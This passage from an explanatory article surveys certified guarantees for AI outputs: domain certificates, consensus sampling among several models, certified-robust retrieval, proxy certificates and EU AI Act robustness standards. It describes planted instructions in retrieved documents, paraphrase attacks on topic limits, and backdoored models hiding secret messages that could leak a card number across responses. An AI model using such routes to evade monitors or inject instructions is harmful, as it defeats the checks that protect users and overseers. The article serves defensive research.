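Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, the main model had eight billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. When they set k so that the system rejected 10% of permitted texts, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts in all three tests. With stricter certificates, the system rejected more permitted answers. The medical model scored 73.4% on a standard test without a certificate. It scored 66.7% with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰, counting only correct answers that the system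 would also let through.

The guarantee concerns the topic of an answer, not whether the answer is harmful. A small guide often can't distinguish a medical statement from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice may pass as easily as good advice. The guide also lacks the prompt's context. In one of the paper's examples, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but give the same answer when asked how often to shower.

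### Adding up the paraphrases

The domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, but someone who wants help with tax fraud can use any wording of the answer. If 20 words in an answer each have one synonym, the answer has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. Even if the probability of each version is below 10⁻⁹, their total probability may reach 10⁻³.

Emde and colleagues suggest a certificate at about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. This is about right if there is only one forbidden answer. With a million versions of that answer, the certificate would allow one forbidden answer every 100 seconds on average if all the requests were attacks. The true rate may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that.

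The paper notes that adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers would limit the total, but calls the sum intractable because F is enormous and hard to describe precisely. Even if someone could compute the sum, it would often be vacuous. For answers of N tokens, it equals 2^(kN)·T times the guide's total probability of writing any forbidden answer of that length. With k = 3 and N = 100, 2^(kN) alone is about 10⁹⁰.

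Keeping the limit on the ratio the same for all lengths would avoid this. If the system accepted an answer only when L(y|x) was at most C times G(y), the probability of a forbidden answer would be at most C·T·G(F), where G(F) is the guide's probability of writing anything forbidden. One could estimate G(F) by sampling many texts from the guide and having a judge read them. But the gap between the two models grows with length even on permitted topics, so a fixed limit would reject most long answers, which is why Emde and colleagues let the limit grow with length.

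In the experiments, F was a finite collection of texts, such as questions and answers about geography, and the certificate at level ε holds only for the texts in that collection. If 1,000 randomly drawn texts all stay below ε, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of texts from the same source exceed it. This estimate doesn't cover texts unlike those in the source, which an attacker can ask for.

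### Agreement among several models

Consensus sampling limits the total probability of any forbidden set without requiring a description of the set. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir designed it in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) for harms that no judge can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a vulnerability planted in a long program. Like VALID, it builds on a method that Vyas and coauthors developed to keep models from reproducing copyrighted text.

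Suppose there are n models, and at least s of them are safe, though nobody knows which. The procedure is:

1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all n.
4. If y is not returned, start again. Abstain after R rounds.

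Suppose s = 2 and three models give an ordinary picture probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 in a billion. The system returns it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. Now suppose one model hides a message in a picture and gives that picture a probability of 1%, while the other two give it one in a billion. The system returns it with a probability of only about 3 in 10 million. Even if the message is invisible, the model that hid it is far more likely than the others to produce that exact picture.

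For any forbidden set, the guarantee is

probability of a forbidden output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

where a model's risk is its total probability of producing something forbidden. In a single round, the chance of returning a particular output equals the average of its s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give it. Adding up over all forbidden outputs gives at most the average risk of those models, and R rounds multiply it by at most R. If the safest models have an average risk of one in a million and R is 10, the system's risk is at most one in 100,000, whether the forbidden set contains one sentence or a million paraphrases.

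With s = 1, this risk bound needs only one safe model, but any unsafe model can then block every answer by giving it a very low probability. To limit abstention, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of safe models that often produce the same outputs. They measure the overlap of two models by adding up the lower of their two probabilities for each output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 10% takes 22 rounds, which also multiplies the risk bound by 22.

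Overlap shrinks quickly as texts get longer. Suppose two safe models choose between two synonyms at each of 100 positions. One picks the first synonym 60% of the time, and the other picks the second 60% of the time. They overlap by 80% at a single position but by only about 4% over the whole text. The bound would then require roughly 100 rounds to keep abstention below 10%. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, since even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method is better suited to short factual answers and yes-or-no decisions.

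A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third was certain to produce its own picture, which made it simple to detect. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%.

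The guarantee is relative to the safest models, which the method does not certify. If a jailbreak gives each of them a 10% chance of a harmful answer, the bound with four rounds is 40%. Many jailbreaks work on several models at once, so the method is better suited to backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in more than n − s models. The bound also applies to one response at a time, and each response can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret. With three rounds that is 2 bits, so a 67-bit card number could in principle leak over 34 responses.

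### Documents planted by an attacker

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can publish a web page which claims that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, or which contains instructions for the chatbot. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, certify answers against an attacker who controls a few of the retrieved passages and may write anything in them. Their system, RobustRAG, keeps the passages apart:

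1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, usually ten in all.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers.
4. The model answers the question again, using only these keywords and none of the passages.

One planted passage can add at most one to the count of any keyword. Suppose the threshold is two, and among the answers from nine clean passages, "Everest" appears eight times, "Nepal" once and "Fuji" never. Whatever the planted tenth passage contains, the system keeps "Everest" and drops "Fuji", so the attacker can only decide whether it keeps "Nepal". That leaves two possible keyword lists and, since the model always gives the same answer to the same input, at most two possible final answers. The certificate is the lower of their scores against the right answer.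 Each additional borderline keyword doubles the number of lists, and the researchers count the certification as failed when there are more than about 15 such keywords.

This avoids having to add up paraphrases, because a judge can read every answer the attacker could cause. Xiang and colleagues score the answers for correctness, but the same procedure could check whether any of them is forbidden. A second version of RobustRAG works on long texts by adding up the next-token probabilities from each passage. Each passage contributes at most 1 to a token's total, so a planted passage can't change the top-ranked token when its lead is large.

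The table shows results for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters and the keyword method. The attack planted instructions in one of ten passages:

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | Ordinary RAG, attacked | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, attacked | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news | 61% | 1% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| Questions from web searches | 57% | 2% | 56% | 55% | 31% |
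| Short biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 18.2 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |

For multiple-choice questions, where a simple vote is enough, certified accuracy reached 69%. A language model graded the biographies, so its mistakes affect those scores. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Certified accuracy fell as the attacker controlled more passages, reaching zero when the attacker controlled five out of ten. Computing a certificate requires the clean passages and the right answer, so it is possible for test questions but not for live ones.

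Reducing passages to keywords loses information, which hurts the biographies most. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole documents instead. Their system also answers the question from each document separately, but then a second model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system selects the largest group of documents without a contradiction, prefers highly ranked documents if there is a tie, and passes the full text of the group to the main model. With GPT-4o-mini and one planted instruction among ten documents, the scores were:

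| Task | System | No attack | Top document attacked | Last document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from web searches | Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Questions from web searches | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Questions from web searches | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Short biographies | Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Short biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
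| Short biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG does better than RobustRAG in every column, but its guarantee is weaker. If the contradiction checker makes no errors, the system selects exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. If the checker can err, Shen and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting a malicious document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the checker's error rates are low enough. The permitted error rate also shrinks as the number of documents grows. With ten documents, two of them malicious, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. With 100 documents, 20 of them malicious, the limit is about 0.6%. The checker they used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately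 difficult one. The theorem does not give a failure probability for the ten documents in the experiment.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument behind center smoothing to retrieved passages. It forms all groups of a given size, turns each group into a vector, and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the vectors. With ten passages in groups of two, a majority of the 45 pairs (28) are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21 are clean if three are. The theorem limits the angle by which poisoned passages can turn the ball's centre. However, the system passes on a weighted average of the passages in the chosen group instead of the centre, and the theorem does not cover that step. In one test with 20% of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. These results are measured rather than certified, because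 a bound on how far the vector turns doesn't establish which answers the language model could give.

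## How can a meaningful guarantee be told from an empty one?

A guarantee can be true and still allow every output that would harm the user. A few short calculations identify most such guarantees, whether the outputs are masks, images or text.

### Comparing with a constant model

A model that gives the same output for every input passes every stability test, and if that output is a refusal, it passes every validity test too. A certified figure therefore means little until we know what such a model would score.

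Suppose road fills 35% of the pixels in a street-scene dataset with 19 classes. A model that labels every pixel "road" has a certified pixel accuracy of 35% at any radius, so a model with 40% is only five points better than one that ignores the images. The problem is easier to see with mean IoU. If every image has the same share of road, the constant model scores 0.35 for road and 0 for the other 18 classes, an average of 0.018. The segmentation model that collapsed under heavy noise had similar figures.

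For a chatbot, a validity guarantee is only informative together with the share of harmless requests that the certified chatbot answers well.

### Comparing with unrelated outputs and repeated runs

A certified distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart outputs normally are. Suppose a certificate guarantees that a face detector's box moves by a Jaccard distance of at most 0.20, and all the test photographs are portraits with the face near the centre. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels that are 10 pixels apart in each direction overlap in 8,100 pixels and cover 11,900 together, so their distance is 0.32. If this is typical of two unrelated portraits, the box can move more than 60% of the distance to another photograph's box without breaking the guarantee. The same bound excludes much more in crowd scenes, where boxes for unrelated faces seldom overlap, so their distance is usually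 1.

Counting the outputs that a certificate fails to exclude is often more informative than comparing averages. If 150 of 1,000 outputs for other test inputs lie within the certified distance of the clean output, the certificate fails to exclude 15% of them. The near-maximal bounds on attribution maps exclude few or no unrelated maps by this count. The count also works for equivalence classes, where no distance exists.

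Repeated runs show how much the output changes without an attack. Suppose two pictures that a generator draws from the same prompt are typically 0.30 apart, and pictures from unrelated prompts are 0.70 apart. A certified bound of 0.35 between single pictures would be strong, because an attack could change the picture little more than rerunning the generator does. A bound of 0.65 would be almost empty. A bound of 0.10 must apply to a fixed starting noise or to an aggregate of many runs, because separate runs already differ by more than that.

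### Counting abstentions

A system can raise its accuracy on certified inputs by abstaining on the difficult ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives ImageNet results for a standard smoothing certificate and a much cheaper substitute. These are the figures at radius 0.5, with the last two rows calculated from the first two:

| Share of images | Standard certificate | Cheaper substitute |
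|---|---|---|
| Certified | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| Certified with the correct label | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| Correct among the certified | 87% | 97% |
| Not certified | 45% | 71% |

The substitute looks better on the certified images alone, but it leaves 71% of all images without a guarantee. The second row counts every abstention as a failure, so abstaining more cannot raise the values in that row.

For every 100 unattacked images, the standard certificate covers about seven wrong labels and the substitute covers about one, but the substitute abstains on about 26 more images. The substitute is therefore the better choice if a wrong label does more than about four times as much harm as an abstention.

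Where the abstentions fall also matters. In a mask of a million pixels, a 1% abstention rate could cover every pixel of 25 distant pedestrians, at 400 pixels each.

### Comparing the perturbation set with real attacks

A certified radius is easier to judge when we compare it with a change an attacker might make. Suppose a sticker on a road sign covers 20 by 20 pixels of a colour image and changes each of the 1,200 values by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean length of this change is √1,200 × 0.5 = 17.3. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 would cover a change of 0.5 to at most one of those values.

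Even mild sensor noise can fall outside the certified ball. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255 has a length of about 1.5. Such noise rarely changes a good model's output, but a certificate with a radius of 0.5 doesn't rule out a change.

A certificate against six replaced words does not cover an attacker who appends 20 words or rewrites the whole prompt. A perturbation set can also be too large, if it contains inputs that have a different right answer.

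### Coarser criteria give larger radii

Let A be the class of outputs that wins the vote under noise, with a share p of the noisy outputs. Let C be a larger class that contains A, with a share q. Every output in A is also in C, so q ≥ p. Because Φ⁻¹ is an increasing function,

σΦ⁻¹(q) ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p).

Merging other classes into the winning class therefore never reduces this radius. But the guarantee for C excludes less, because C contains A and an output can leave A without leaving C.

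Suppose a model reads a photographed prescription for 5 mg of a drug. With σ = 0.5, and ignoring sampling error, the choice of class could have these effects:

| What counts as the same answer | Share of noisy answers | Certified radius | What an attacker could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg, in any wording | 60% | 0.13 | a different wording |
| Any dose that is safe | 85% | 0.52 | a dose too low to work |
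| Any answer that names a dose | 99% | 1.16 | an overdose |
| Any text at all | 100% | unlimited | anything |

The empty guarantee in the last row has the largest radius, so comparing the radii of two systems makes sense only if both use the same criterion. The choice of criterion depends on how the output will be used, not on the mathematics. Someone screening for overdoses could use the criterion in the second row, but a pharmacist filling the prescription needs the one in the first.

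Merging classes can also backfire. A sharper formula for the radius, which Cohen and coauthors also proved, uses the share p₂ of the strongest rival:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If the winning class has 60% and four other classes have 10% each, the certified radius is 0.38. Merging those four into a single class with 40% reduces the radius to 0.13. A coarser grouping increases the radius only if it enlarges the winning class.

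### From distance to harm

A bound on output distance limits harm when the harm changes slowly with distance. Let ℓ(z) be the loss, a number for the harm that output z does in a given situation. Suppose that for any two outputs z and z′,

|ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L · D(z, z′).

If a certificate guarantees that the attacked output stays within ε₂ of the clean one, then

ℓ(f(x′)) ≤ ℓ(f(x)) + Lε₂.

A guarantee could be meaningful for an AI-controlled insulin pump, which AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, uses as an example of a device whose safety depends on how strongly its output reacts to its inputs. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 mg/dl, and a certificate guarantees that an attack can change the dose by at most 0.2 units. The attack can then shift blood sugar by at most 50 × 0.2 = 10 mg/dl. This limit covers only the error the attack adds, so if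 the dose was already wrong by one unit without an attack, the total error can reach 60 mg/dl.

No finite L exists when the loss jumps. Suppose a car has to brake for an obstacle, but does so only if it estimates the distance to be below 20 metres. An estimate of 19.99 metres makes it stop, with a loss of 0, and an estimate of 20.01 metres leads to a collision, with a loss of 1. These estimates are 0.02 metres apart, so L must be at least 50. Estimates 0.0002 metres apart on either side of the threshold require an L of at least 5,000, and we can choose estimates as close together as we like.

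The certificate may still be useful in this case. If the clean estimate is 17 metres and an attack can shift it by at most 2 metres, every attacked estimate is below 20 metres, so the car brakes. This works as long as the loss doesn't jump within the certified distance of the clean output.

There is also no finite L if the distance between a harmless output and a harmful one is zero. Total variation distance, for example, ignores a uniform change in brightness. In a CT scan, brightness indicates tissue density, so such a change could alter a diagnosis.

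For text, a finite L may exist but be useless. Suppose losses range from 0 to 100, and D counts changed words. Different texts are at least one word apart, so L = 100 always works. But "Take the tablets" and "Don't take the tablets" may differ in loss by 100, so L can't be smaller. Even a certificate that allows only one changed word then gives a bound of 100, which the loss can't exceed anyway.

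Smoothing can avoid L because "is the loss at most 10?" is a yes-or-no question. If the answer is "yes" for 95% of the noisy outputs, it is still "yes" for at least 74% after a perturbation of length σ. However, someone has to compute the loss for every noisy output, which may require simulating the later task or knowing the right answer.

### Comparing the criteria

The table compares the main ways of deciding whether an output has changed too much:

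| Criterion | Agreement with people | Properties for proofs | Cost | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel or token equality | Poor: counts harmless changes as failures | Yes-or-no question for each part | Very cheap to check, but many parts need certificates | Easy to violate without doing harm |
| IoU | Good for one object, poor for small objects in pooled scores | One minus IoU is a metric | Cheap | Erasing a small object may hardly lower a pooled score |
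| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | Poor for images | Metric | Very cheap | Easy: a small, important change has a short length |
| Perceptual distance | Better than ℓ2 for overall appearance, but can miss small details | LPIPS obeys only a relaxed triangle inequality, but its square root obeys the exact one | One or more network runs per comparison | Attackers can target the network |
| Text similarity | Moderate at best | Often not symmetric, and may break the triangle inequality | Cheap if it counts words or characters | Easy: a lost "not" hardly changes the score |
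| Equivalence class | Depends on the judge | Yes-or-no question once there is a fixed reference | Often one judge call per noisy answer | Attackers can exploit answers that the judge wrongly merges |
| Forbidden set | Depends on the list or the judge, and ignores all other errors | Yes-or-no question | Cheap for a list, one judge call per output otherwise | Paraphrases get around lists, and some answers fool judges |
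| Loss in a later task | Best, if the task is what the user will do | Yes-or-no question once there is a threshold | Often the highest | Hard, unless the later task uses a model that attackers can fool |

The smoothing bound works with any yes-or-no result, even a judge's verdict, so mathematical convenience is a weak reason for choosing a criterion. It is harder to tell whether the verdict is right.

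Combining two criteria can cover some of the weaknesses of each. For a restored scan, a guarantee could require both a small Euclidean distance and an unchanged result from a tumour detector. Erasing a small tumour may satisfy the first requirement but should violate the second. Both certificates must hold for the same perturbations.

### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, published in November 2026, argues that paying for a guarantee on every single input is often wasteful, because most inputs are not under attack. It replaces the certificate with a cheap test, a proxy, and limits how often the proxy is wrong on average:

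1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive, and run the standard certificate on each.
2. Define the proxy. It adds noise to an input once, runs the model once, and approves the label if the label's score is above a threshold λ.
3. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy rarely approves an input that the standard certificate rejected.
4. In use, run only the proxy. If it doesn't approve, abstain or fall back on the standard certificate.

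An attack can raise the rate of false approvals, so the calibration has to aim lower than the tolerated rate α. By the smoothing bound, the target for attacks up to length r is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the target is 1.6% at radius 0.25, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration adds one imaginary failure to allow for the unseen input, so with n calibration inputs the calculated rate can't fall below 1/(n + 1). Reaching 0.08% therefore requires more than 1,200 inputs. The experiments used 200 to 500, so the basic method gives no certificates at radius 0.75.

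These are the results on ImageNet with a standard network. A false approval here is an approval that the standard certificate does not support:

| Radius | Standard certificate: certified and correct | Proxy: certified and correct | Proxy: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

The standard certificate took 2,000 runs per image. The proxy takes one, plus another 50 to choose the label, so it needs about 39 times fewer runs in total. For comparison, the large network of Hu and colleagues certifies 41.2% of the images at radius 0.14 with a single run, and its guarantee holds for each image.

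Using the standard certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image saves much less. At radius 0.14, this took 829 runs on average and certified 72.4% of the images, versus 70.1% for the standard certificate alone. The extra 2.3% of images are exactly those the proxy wrongly approved, so they add no proven robustness.

Calibrating with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input takes more computation but extends the method to larger perturbations. With a stronger image model, the method certified 38.9% of the images at radius 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the standard certificate.

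An approval gives little assurance about the particular input that received it, because the tolerance α limits false approvals as a share of all inputs rather than of approved inputs. If the proxy approves a fraction a of all inputs, up to α/a of its approvals may be false. With α = 5% and a = 29%, this is about one in six.

The problem was severe in the text experiment, where the model sorted news articles into four topics and the attacker could insert tokens. With one insertion, the proxy certified 70.7% of the articles, compared with 89.3% for the standard certificate. With five, it certified only 4.5%. False approvals, which the standard certificate did not support, made up 3.3% of all articles. This was within the 5% tolerance, but it was almost three quarters of the proxy's approvals. Many of the falsely approved articles may still be robust, because the standard certificate can reject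 robust inputs.

The guarantee also shares the limits of conformal coverage. According to the paper, the risk can exceed α for rare classes and for a particular calibration set. In one ImageNet test without perturbations, the measured rate was 5.8%, above the 5% tolerance.

The paper recommends the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the compute-heavy certificate. It doesn't suit a single decision with serious consequences. A constant classifier would again pass. The experiments cover only classifiers, but the method accepts any certificate with a yes-or-no result, so a statement such as "this mask keeps an IoU of at least 0.8" could in principle replace the label.

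### Who sets the thresholds?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices and hiring tools, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It gives no metric or threshold. The article requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but has no such rule for robustness.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that no universal threshold for robustness could work. They distinguish "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should remain stable, from "robustness to what", the set of perturbations. Both depend on what the system is used for. They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system with six kinds of adversarial attack, and the tuberculosis system by switching from Chinese to American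 X-rays. Passing one test would be little evidence that a system could pass the other.

The law leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. A high-risk system that follows these standards counts as complying with the corresponding requirements. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's request calls for verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options for different purposes. They doubt that general standards can provide this, and propose adding standards for each field and a regularly updated collection of tests.

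European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, which covers quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. For general-purpose models, which include large language models, the Commission had not even requested standards.

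Work on robustness standards is at an early stage. In December 2025, AESIA expected the second part of a planned series on trustworthy AI to cover accuracy and robustness, but Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview from July, lists that part as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's project page, shows that work on a separate part for robustness began on 4 August 2026. Standards for evaluating computer vision and language systems were also still in development in July.

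The draft closest to the subject is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". A harmless rewording of the output would not count, which is sensible for structured outputs. But an output that wrongly stays the same after a small change to the input does not seem to count either. The definition gives no numbers for "small" or "significantly", and someone has to decide what is unwanted. The draft says it offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure and justify it in their documentation.

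The procedure leaves less time than usual to object to such wording. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments are then left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

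For now, providers mostly choose their own criteria. In its non-binding guide, AESIA recommends that they select metrics according to the system's purpose and risks. In its example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, the design team also sets the thresholds. A provider could therefore choose a criterion that even a model that always gives the same output would meet.

Another example in the guide is a system that detects false reports to the authorities. The provider tests it by replacing 5% of the words in each report at random. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 possible replacements for one critical word in a report would change the result. The chance that a random version contains one of them is 5% × 20/20,000, or 1 in 20,000. A test with 1,000 versions would find the weakness only about 5% of the time, but an attacker could search for it word by word. A good result on this test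 therefore shows only that the system tolerates accidental changes in wording. AESIA covers deliberate attacks in a separate guide on cybersecurity.
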